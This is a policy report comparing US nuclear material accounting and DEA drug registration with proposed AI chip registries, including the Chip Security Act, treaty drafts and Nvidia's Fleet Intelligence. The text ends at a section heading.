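# Nuclear material accounting and drug registration as models for AI chip registries

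## What nuclear material accounting, drug registration and chip registries are

Nuclear material accounting, drug registration and AI chip registries are three ways for a government to keep track of goods that private parties hold lawfully and could misuse. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear activity, requires companies and laboratories to account for the uranium and plutonium they hold. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the people and firms that make, distribute, prescribe and dispense controlled drugs. Both practices go back more than fifty years. A chip registry is an official record of who holds each AI chip and where. The idea is newer and still mostly a proposal. Governments might want a registry for several reasons, including export control, but this report focuses on detecting prohibited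 AI training inside a country.

### Accelerators, and why a state would count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure the capacity of other chips against Nvidia's H100, in "H100-equivalents". Training means adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. The computer runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how to change each weight to improve the result, makes the changes, and repeats this up to millions of times. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) says the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so Shavit distinguishes data-center accelerators from gaming processors by the speed of their links to other chips.

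The number of chips matters because it strongly affects how long a large training run takes, as a rough calculation shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) and require official approval for runs above 10^22. An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves half that speed in practice, one chip would take 2 × 10^9 seconds, or about 63 years, to reach the 10^24 threshold, and a thousand chips would take about 23 days.

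The draft also forbids anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The cap on chips therefore makes the ban fairly hard to evade but does little to prevent evasion of the approval rule.

A state that has signed an agreement of this kind has to answer for every company on its territory, but it cannot tell from outside a building what the machines inside are doing. Shavit points out that training a useful model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Someone therefore has to inspect the chips or the records they produce. When a country has large numbers of chips, inspectors can only check a sample, and a sample drawn from an incomplete list is no evidence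 about the chips missing from it. The basic case for a registry is that it gives inspectors a list of the chips that exist, although detecting prohibited training still requires separate checks on those chips.

The case rests on the disputed premise that advanced training will keep needing large, visible clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Ansari also cites the sceptic Milton Mueller, who regards AI computing as just distributed computing and thinks controlling it would require controlling the whole networked infrastructure. But spreading out a training run does little to reduce the number of chips it needs. If anything, it makes a list of chip holders more useful, since satellite pictures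 and power bills would no longer reveal the site. Better algorithms are the harder problem, because every year they lower the number of chips needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues accept that their thresholds might have to move.

### The NRC and material in private hands

American nuclear material accounting began as bookkeeping for government property. In the early years of the nuclear age, the federal government owned all special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission lent it to scientists and organizations and had a financial duty to know where it was. The NRC's *Material Control and Accounting*, a short official history, compares the procedure to a bank account with deposits and withdrawals, except that plutonium can't be counted like money. Staff have to weigh and analyse it, as they would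 gold.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private parties hold special nuclear material under license, and in 1964 Congress ended compulsory federal ownership. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC, which owns no special nuclear material, took over regulation. Accounting that had tracked material the government lent out became a security measure. The NRC's stated aim is now to verify that nobody has stolen the material or diverted it to unauthorized users. Its *Description of Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 74*, a paper justifying the reporting burden, ties the rules to a national security duty to prevent or detect the loss or theft of quantities that someone could use in a clandestine nuclear device. That duty also covers the appearance of such a loss, so a facility that cannot show where its material is has a problem even if none is missing.

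The rules cover material control and material accounting. Material control consists of measures that prevent a loss or reveal it quickly, such as seals, monitoring and limits on access. Material accounting is slower. Staff measure what is in each area of the plant, keep records, and periodically compare the records with a physical inventory. The gap between the records and the inventory is called the inventory difference. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* distinguishes two cases. At a site that holds only separate, identifiable objects, the difference should be zero, and anything else is a serious problem. At a plant that processes loose powder or liquid, staff expect some difference every time, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks in the pipes. A chip registry would resemble the first, simpler case, because chips have serial numbers and don't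 need to be weighed.

Much of this effort is aimed at people with authorized access. Most known thefts of nuclear material have involved such insiders, and fences and guards do little to stop them. An employee who takes small amounts over many months may never trigger an alarm, and the NRC regards the physical inventory as the most reliable way to catch that kind of loss. The inventory also deters theft if employees know about it, because they expect the next count to reveal missing material.

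These rules may change. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reform itself, and the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists a proposed licensing rule for microreactors that would affect Part 74 of the agency's regulations, which contains the accounting requirements. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones. As of 13 August 2026, Part 74 was still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal rules, and its definitions had last changed in 2015.

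### The IAEA checks states

The NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use the word "safeguards" for different programs. The NRC supervises license holders to guard against theft, while the IAEA supervises governments to guard against violations by the governments themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. The inspectors check whether a state is diverting material from its own power program or running an undeclared plant.

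The international system depends on domestic accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states meet their reporting duties by making domestic operators track and report their material, and the IAEA then verifies the states' reports. The United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, did not have to take part but volunteered. It agreed with the IAEA to keep a national accounting system, and the resulting database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, holds inventories and transactions for the whole country.

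A registry can record declared holdings accurately and still miss the undeclared ones it is meant to find. The IAEA's inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In the years before 1991, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting declared sites next to the secret work. States later agreed to Additional Protocols, which give inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites.

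A domestic regulator is better placed here than the IAEA was, because police can get a warrant to search a warehouse in their own country, though they still need a reason to suspect that particular warehouse. Baker finds some value even in false declarations, because a cheat who has to file a site-by-site report must tell a detailed lie, and inspecting a single site may be enough to expose it.

### The DEA and the closed system

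The Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is the basis of US drug registration. The DEA, founded in 1973, administers it. The Act sorts controlled drugs into five schedules according to their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use and the dependence they cause. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, which people may lawfully handle for little except research. Schedule II holds medicines with a high potential for abuse, such as oxycodone and fentanyl. The risks fall from there to Schedule V, which includes cough syrups with a little codeine. Controls loosen as the risks fall, so a pharmacist must do far more to dispense oxycodone than to dispense the cough syrup.

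Hospitals need most of these substances, so Congress could not simply ban them. It set up a "closed system" in which anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses a controlled drug must register, and registrants may pass the drug only to one another until it reaches a patient. A manufacturer sells to a registered wholesaler, the wholesaler sells to a registered pharmacy, and the pharmacy dispenses to a patient on a registered doctor's prescription. Patients, whom the Act calls "ultimate users", do not register, nor do ordinary freight carriers or registrants' employees doing their jobs. The government has a list of all other handlers, and each sale between businesses leaves two sets of records that should agree, one from each registrant.

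Drug registration is meant to stop diversion, the movement of a drug from its lawful holder or use to an unlawful one, but it doesn't guarantee good conduct. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could charge a registered physician as a trafficker for prescribing large quantities of methadone with little regard for medicine. The doctor had the right to prescribe methadone but used that right criminally. A chip registry would face this problem acutely, because a data center could break a training limit with chips that it bought openly, registered correctly and never moved, while every registry entry remained accurate.

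### Where the comparison comes from

Scholars had compared AI with nuclear arms control for some years before anyone worked out how the comparison applied to counting chips. Baker cites Matthijs Maas's 2019 article on military AI and a 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. Two papers examined it in spring 2023. In March, Shavit proposed a directory linking each chip's identifier to its owner, chiefly so that inspectors could draw random samples from it. In April, Baker reviewed how nuclear verification had worked and sketched how inspectors could verify accounts of AI chips by similar means.

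Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on very large training runs would shrink to ones that nuclear arms control had managed. This would require engineers to develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing company secrets, and governments to start with a limited system that they can extend later. Baker also lists places where the analogy fails. The nuclear treaties followed a clear demonstration of what the weapons could do, and nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a piece of software was for. Baker was writing about treaties, and described the chip-accounting sketch as proof that such a system could work, explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

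Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Ansari likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy and rates the registry as achievable in the near term. Ansari also gives four limits of the analogy: border detectors can pick up radioactive material but not chips, the IAEA works only with the consent of states, the nuclear regime took decades to build, and model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied and spread once someone gains access to them.

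Some of these limits matter much less than others for a registry inside one country. A legislature doesn't need the consent of the firms it regulates, and it can set up a domestic register much faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty system. The copying of weights is a serious problem, but it concerns models that have already been trained, which a chip registry couldn't recall. The limit on detection at a distance still applies in full, because a regulator who loses track of a chip has no instrument that can find it from outside.

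Ansari rates registries highly for treaties, because there they mirror IAEA practice, but does not count them among the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation. This reflects the analogy's origins in papers that took the IAEA as their nuclear model. The NRC, a national regulator with license holders, inspectors and the power to fine, is a closer model for a domestic chip registry.

None of the three works compares DEA registration with a chip registry at any length. Ansari also considers chemical weapons inspection and the rules that make banks identify their customers, and mentions a proposal for production controls modelled on pharmaceutical manufacturing standards, but those standards govern how firms make a drug, not who receives it. This report's comparison of the drug rules with the registry proposals is therefore original analysis, and it has had none of the scrutiny that the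 nuclear comparison has received. It is worth making because accelerators are ordinary commercial goods, and the DEA has to track such goods through wholesalers, pharmacies and clinics all over the country, whereas the NRC deals with comparatively few license holders.

The comparison has five parts, each of which addresses a weakness in the one before. Registration establishes who may hold the item and the quantity above which they must register. Transfer records track the item between holders, since a list of holders goes out of date with the first resale. Inventory checks compare those records with what is physically on the premises. Holders must file loss reports when the two disagree, or when items are stolen or destroyed. Inspections are meant to find problems that holders have not reported.

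## Chip registries proposed and in use

Proposed chip registries differ in purpose and in how many of these five parts they include. Most would help the United States keep advanced chips out of countries it distrusts. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a register directly to enforce a limit on training.

Two other designs come from researchers. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) proposed a US register under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched a "Secure Chips Agreement" between the United States and its allies. The design closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in December 2026. The table below uses the version that Representative Bill Huizenga submitted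 in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

| | Cheng | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Huizenga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips | High-end AI chips | State-of-the-art data-center AI chips | Chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, plus all new production | Data-center AI chips sent to, or moved within, foreign countries |
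| Who reports | Two or three US vendors, then anyone who transfers a chip | Producers, sellers and resellers, with six companies as a minimum | Governments | Anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports such a chip |
| Which data | Manufacture and each transfer | Unique ID, owner and each transfer, up to destruction | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, connections between chips | Location and current end user |
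| Who keeps the record | BIS | The participating states | The treaty's technical agency | Commerce, if it chooses to |
| Who checks it | BIS | Random audits, from chip factories to data centers | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips | Commerce, using methods it approves |

### Registers that begin at the factory

Cheng's design depends on only a few companies selling AI chips. In 2024 Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end ones, according to Convergence Analysis, which published the report. BIS could therefore cover nearly every chip sold by dealing with two or three firms. But most other chip designers keep their chips in their own data centers and rent out access instead of selling them. A register that covered only vendors would miss those chips, including the ones Google designs and uses to train its largest models. Missing them may be tolerable for export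 control, since a chip that never leaves its maker's building is hard to smuggle, but it would leave a large gap in a register meant to detect training.

Requiring reports of later transfers raises a different problem because many of those transfers take place abroad. The United States has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. Convergence Analysis suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, and cutting off companies that refuse to report, though it expects allies to object. A purely domestic register avoids this difficulty because Congress can order US resellers to report.

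Money is a problem in either case. The president could order BIS to set up a register at once, but BIS was already badly short of funds, and only Congress can normally provide more. Convergence Analysis thought in 2024 that a gridlocked Congress was unlikely to legislate soon. It also thought registration was more likely than on-chip security features, which it considered hard to build and probably possible to bypass. A later bill in Congress, however, makes checks on chips compulsory and the register optional.

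Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would come in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique digital or physical ID, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a shared registry. Belfield suggests that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. This list includes four companies that design AI chips for their own use (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), but it leaves out AMD, one of the vendors in Cheng's design, and all the smaller firms that rent out GPUs.

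The next stage would add a chain of custody, a paper trail showing who is responsible for each chip. If a chip turned up where it shouldn't be, the last recorded holder would be held responsible, so every holder would have a reason to report a sale promptly. Auditors would visit randomly selected suppliers and data centers. After that, the participating states could require security features on new chips. Finally, they would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety standards.

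Belfield suggests that governments could set a similar condition within their own countries, letting a company build up a large stock of advanced chips only if the company submits to oversight. This is similar to DEA registration, where a firm that loses its registration also loses its lawful suppliers. The condition would help enforce the register, because a company caught evading the register would have trouble buying the next generation of chips.

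The importance of registering existing chips depends on how quickly chips become obsolete. Belfield argues that companies can't usefully stockpile them, since older models fall behind within months or years. This is a good argument about competition at the frontier, but it applies much less well to a fixed legal limit on training, because an old chip does the same number of operations as it did when new. A thousand H100s would reach the treaty draft's limit in a few weeks, whatever newer chips are on sale. A register of only new chips would therefore leave out existing chips that could be used to break the limit for as long as they kept working.

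### A register of clusters

Scher and colleagues start with existing chips. Their draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster above the size limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register, which the government would then update at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, and their owners would then use them remotely.

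The opening inventory would be easiest for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find the smallest sites, governments would have to use domestic powers: compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centers, and police investigations where someone seems to be hiding chips. The draft therefore relies on sales records for small sites, but these may be incomplete because nobody had to keep them for this purpose.

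The draft would not require owners of a few loose accelerators to register them, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and notice new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of all such chips and sales, but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed the clusters. If that guess is wrong, someone could assemble an illegal cluster from chips that each owner had held lawfully.

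The treaty would treat new chips more strictly. Its technical agency would coordinate monitoring from the fabrication of the processor and its memory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. After installation, inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

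The draft also requires governments to record how the chips are connected, which none of the other designs does. A regulator who knows only that a company owns 2,000 accelerators can't tell whether they form one cluster or sit in a hundred unconnected offices. The company could train a large model far more easily on the cluster. Inspectors can use the connection records to decide which sites to visit first, although the records don't show what the chips are computing.

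### What the Chip Security Act would do

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The bill covered advanced AI processors and the computers that contain them, as defined by export-control categories. Commerce could also have verified who owned each exported chip and where it was, and kept a record of each covered product's location and current end user. Companies with export licenses would have had to supply the information.

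The June 2026 amendment repeats the sentence about the record word for word, but it extends the duty to supply the information from license holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a chip bound for a foreign country. That could include a data-center security contractor. The record is still optional, since Commerce "may" keep one and could carry out every duty in the amendment without it.

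What Commerce must do, within a year of enactment, is require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands there. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The 2025 bill demanded location verification specifically. Under the amendment, Commerce can accept any of several methods:

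- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable;
- signal-based checks, in which a trusted server contacts the chip and uses the reply to estimate its distance;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

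Only the signal-based check requires the chip itself to do anything. An inventory is much like the one the NRC requires for uranium, except that it relies on serial numbers instead of weights. A statement that all chips are accounted for is weaker because it comes from the holder. The amendment partly makes up for this by requiring the company to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could probably qualify. A local firm that bought its chips outright would find it harder to qualify unless Commerce judged it reliable.

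Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections under the bill would be "periodic" when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, was reading the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, but the June amendment has the same wording. Rehman worries that a holder with advance warning could move incriminating items off the site. I think this is only half right for smuggling, because the evidence would be missing chips, and a holder who had sold them to a Chinese buyer would have to get chips with the same serial numbers back before the count. The objection holds fully for a limit on training, where the problem would be extra, undeclared chips, and a few days' warning might be enough to remove them.

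The amendment also dropped the part of the 2025 bill most relevant to training. Cotton's text directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and called for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment omits both. It still lets Commerce examine other methods of preventing unauthorized use, so Commerce could study workloads but doesn't have to. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will run, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

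The deadlines are also longer. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them, compared with 180 days for the main requirement in 2025. It would assess possible improvements within two years and could take another two years to require them. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the schedule. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it found, among other things, that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

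### Chips inside the United States

Under one clause of the June amendment, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to apply its requirements to covered chips in the United States. This does not forbid a domestic record, and the sentence that permits a record refers to covered products without limiting them to exports. But the amendment lets Commerce demand information only about chips going to foreign countries, and verify the location and ownership only of chips already exported. A domestic record would therefore depend on information that companies volunteered or that another law required.

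The exclusion mostly confirms a limit already in the bill. The 2025 text had no such clause, but its powers to collect information also applied only to exports. Under either version, a company could buy 50,000 accelerators from Nvidia and install them in Texas without having to report them, so Commerce could end up knowing more about exported accelerators than about those in the United States.

This is close to a complete gap for a registry meant to detect prohibited training inside the United States. It even weakens the bill against smuggling, because someone can buy chips from an American dealer as a domestic customer and ship them abroad without a license. Those chips would have no entry in the record and might have no working location check either. The DEA handles the equivalent problem by starting its controls with the manufacturer, so a drug already has a documented history before anyone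 tries to divert it.

Congress would therefore need to pass a separate law, or substantially change the Chip Security Act, to create a domestic registry and a legal duty to report to it. The Act could still make that law easier to write, because Commerce would already have a working definition of the relevant chips, rules for sharing data securely, and perhaps a database. If Nvidia met the export rules with software or firmware, it could put the same code on chips it sold in the United States.

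### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Act had not become law as of 4 December 2026, and Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill meant to include it. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add the Act and two other export-control measures to that bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The other measures were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of certain advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

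Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and expected the full package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill. Negotiators could still change them, so the June amendment is only a guide to the final Act.

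### Nvidia's own record

While Congress negotiated, Nvidia was building its own record through Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects information from more than 100,000 GPUs in customers' data centers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, but it gave no start date.

In the table's terms, Nvidia keeps the record, which covers only its own chips and includes reports from the operators' machines. This is practical because Nvidia knows what it made and whom it sold it to, and it can put conditions on future sales without a new statute. Its customers also have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their main supplier.

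Nvidia can't search a warehouse or fine someone who bought its chips second-hand. It would also be policing its own customers, which gives it some reason not to look too closely at large buyers. NRC license holders and DEA registrants keep the first set of records too, but a government agency can inspect them. A regulator who wanted to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as a registry would need a legal right to the data and a way to check that the data was complete.

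The service also covers only a small share of the millions of data-center GPUs that Nvidia has sold. Like the Chip Security Act, the new requirement doesn't apply within the United States. American neoclouds don't have to join, so neither the bill nor Nvidia's rule would produce a full list of accelerators in the country.

### Whether location checks would work

The chip industry has objected that the bill's requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to a notice in Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers in the House, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. A private remark relayed by a supporter of the bill is not very strong evidence, but this one comes from the company with the most relevant engineers and goes against the industry's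 public position.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most about 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because network congestion could also cause it. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but over that distance it would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure.

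Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. If a smuggler could extract the chip's secret key, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that on-chip controls able to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure but potentially workable versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate. It therefore seems fair to call checks that must survive a determined attack "untested", but "infeasible" looks too strong if the checks only need to catch a careless reseller. Fleet Intelligence is some evidence that large numbers of GPUs can report to a central service, but it provides little evidence of how the system would perform if an operator tried to deceive it.

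The objection is also weaker against the June amendment than against Cotton's original bill, which required location verification on every exported chip. The amendment would let Commerce accept an in-person count of serial numbers, which is slow and costs money but needs no new technology.

Even if signal timing worked perfectly, it would be less useful for a domestic registry than for export controls. Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, so an error of a few hundred kilometers often won't matter. A regulator looking for an undeclared cluster needs to know which building it is in. Even a reply within one millisecond only places a chip within about 100 kilometers of the server, an area that could hold dozens of data centers.

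## Who must register, and above what quantity

The NRC's accounting requirements increase with the amount of material a license holder has. The DEA mostly ignores quantity and bases registration on what a person does with the drug, so a pharmacy has to register before it stocks its first oxycodone tablet. Most chip proposals set a quantity threshold, as the NRC does, so they have to specify how to add up chips of different speeds and whose chips to count together.

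### NRC licenses and the three categories

Part 70 of the NRC's regulations forbids anyone to acquire, possess, use or transfer special nuclear material without a license. For a few minor uses, such as small plutonium sources for calibrating instruments, the regulation grants a "general license" to anyone who meets its conditions. Everyone else must apply and describe the material, its purpose, the site, the staff's training and the safety procedures. The NRC must refuse if it finds that a license would harm the common defense and security or put public health at unreasonable risk.

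How much a license holder then has to do depends largely on the category of the material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 70.4 Definitions* sets out three, which roughly track how useful the material would be to someone building a bomb:

| | Plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235 enriched to between 10% and 20% | Uranium-235 enriched to less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
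| Category I | 5,000 g or more, where grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium) | – | – |
| Category II | More than 1,000 g, where grams = U-235 + 2 × (U-233 + plutonium), but below Category I | 10,000 g or more | – |
| Category III | More than 15 g by simple addition, but below Category II | More than 1,000 g but less than 10,000 g | 10,000 g or more |

The formulas stop a license holder from staying in a lower category by holding a mix of materials. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 800 grams of plutonium. Either would be Category II on its own. Together they come to 3,000 + 2.5 × 800 = 5,000 grams, which is Category I.

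The NRC counts a gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235 in its top category, 2 grams in the middle category and 1 gram in the bottom one. Plutonium counts for more in the upper two categories because a bomb needs less of it. The NRC uses a separate unit, the "effective kilogram", to decide who needs a full accounting system. For most enriched uranium, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 400 kilograms of uranium at 5% enrichment, but only about 1.2 kilograms at 90%.

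### How duties grow

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* generally requires anyone licensed to hold one gram or more of the material to report transfers and regularly file a statement of what came in, what went out and what remains. Anyone licensed to hold more than 350 grams must also take a physical inventory at least once a year, but can keep the results on file without submitting them.

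A processing plant with more than one effective kilogram of Category III material needs an accounting plan that the NRC has approved, and must have someone independent assess the system every two years. A Category II plant must count its material every nine months, and its checks must be able to catch records falsified by any one employee or by two working together. A Category I plant must count every two months at first, but can switch to every six once the NRC is satisfied. It must also test its processes for sudden losses between counts.

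The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a single cluster limit, without tiers like the NRC's. A company with 16 H100-equivalents can keep them in its own office, while a company with 17 must move them to a declared facility open to inspectors, just as a company with 100,000 must. A single cutoff is easier to explain, but it gives companies near the limit a strong reason to stay just under it or hide the extra chip. A chip registry could use tiers like the NRC's and require very little of the smallest holders, perhaps an annual online declaration.

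The NRC adds up the material at each site, and can combine neighboring sites if the same license holder controls them and they are close enough together. A company with 4,900 formula grams in Virginia and 4,900 in Tennessee would normally have two Category II sites and no Category I site. This makes sense when the concern is theft, since a thief would have to rob both sites to get a Category I quantity.

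The rules are also looser for material divided into small containers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 74.4 Definitions* excludes material from Category IA, the most sensitive class, if each container holds so little that a thief would need more than a hundred of them to reach the Category I amount. Neither concession would work for a limit on AI training, where the potential violator is the owner. An owner can use chips at two sites without stealing from either, and dividing the chips into small groups hinders the owner only if the groups can't work together.

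### The June 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NRC proposed *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, which would make it easier to get a license and in some cases remove the need for one. It would not change Part 74, which contains the accounting duties.

The NRC can currently deny a license if the applicant starts construction before the license is approved. The proposal would let most applicants build at their own risk, and would drop a requirement to apply at least nine months before construction. The Atomic Energy Act would still require enrichment and reprocessing plants to wait. Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, could choose to be licensed under Part 70 instead of through the present two-step process of a construction permit followed by an operating license. In 2009 the NRC identified 23 gaps in its rules for such plants, and the proposal fills some of them and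 leaves applicants to deal with the rest case by case. Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) adds that the changes would speed up the licensing of plants that make plutonium fuel.

Two of the new exemptions are more relevant to chips. Under one, experimental fuel plants that the Department of Energy has authorized would need no NRC license until they became commercial. A chip registry would face pressure for a similar exemption, since governments sponsor some very large computers. Exempting those computers would leave some of the machines most capable of a prohibited training run off the registry.

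The other exemption covers radioactive material inside very large components, or in structures whose access blocks weigh at least 2,000 kilograms. The holder would still need a security plan and a written analysis, but the NRC reasons that nobody could take such things without cranes and considerable time. A full rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs well over a ton and would be similarly hard to steal. That would justify relaxing precautions against theft, but the rack should still be registered because the register is meant to check on its owner.

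### Who registers with the DEA

DEA registration has no minimum quantity. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), registrants include manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, prescribers, importers, exporters, researchers, testing laboratories, addiction treatment programs, teaching institutions and "reverse distributors", which take back unwanted drugs for disposal. A firm that both manufactures and distributes generally needs a separate registration for each activity at each location.

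Pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners renew their DEA registrations every three years, while manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and researchers renew every year. The DEA therefore looks more often at the businesses that handle drugs in bulk, even though it sets no quantity threshold.

The DEA's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* reports more than 2.2 million registrants, a number growing by about 3% a year. More than 1.9 million of them are medical practitioners. The DEA's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) gave the total as 1.8 million.

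The DEA applies a public-interest test to applicants. For a doctor, it considers the state licensing board's recommendation, the applicant's experience with controlled drugs, any related convictions, compliance with drug laws, and other conduct that may threaten public health and safety. It must register a doctor who has state authority to handle the drugs unless it finds that doing so would be against the public interest. But it can register a company to make Schedule I or II drugs only if it finds that registration would serve the public interest.

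With so many applicants, staff can't apply this test very closely. The Inspector General found that between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, the DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without staff review. Specialists reviewed about 672,000 other applications, or roughly 11 per specialist every working day at the July 2025 staffing level of 81. The DEA objects to the term "auto-approved", noting that applicants must answer questions about their background and certify their answers under threat of prosecution. That threat may deter some people from lying, but the answers are still self-reported.

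The damage looks modest so far. The auditors checked 300 practitioners and found three with expired state licenses. Another eight had arrests and probation on their licensing records. The rules required staff to refer all eight for further review, but they referred only two. The DEA later looked at the other six and found no action against them over controlled drugs. The auditors chose the 300 by judgment, not at random, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole list.

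A domestic chip registry could have far fewer names if it exempted small holders, as the DEA exempts patients. In its budget submission, the DEA also asks Congress to require everyone who manufactures, imports, exports or distributes pill presses to register, put serial numbers on the machines, and keep and report sales records. Pill presses are more like AI accelerators than pills are, because they are durable commercial machines with mostly lawful uses. Congress would have to pass a law before the DEA could impose these requirements, which suggests that even a regulator with 2.2 million registrants can't add a new kind of equipment on its own.

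### Revocation and the 2016 law

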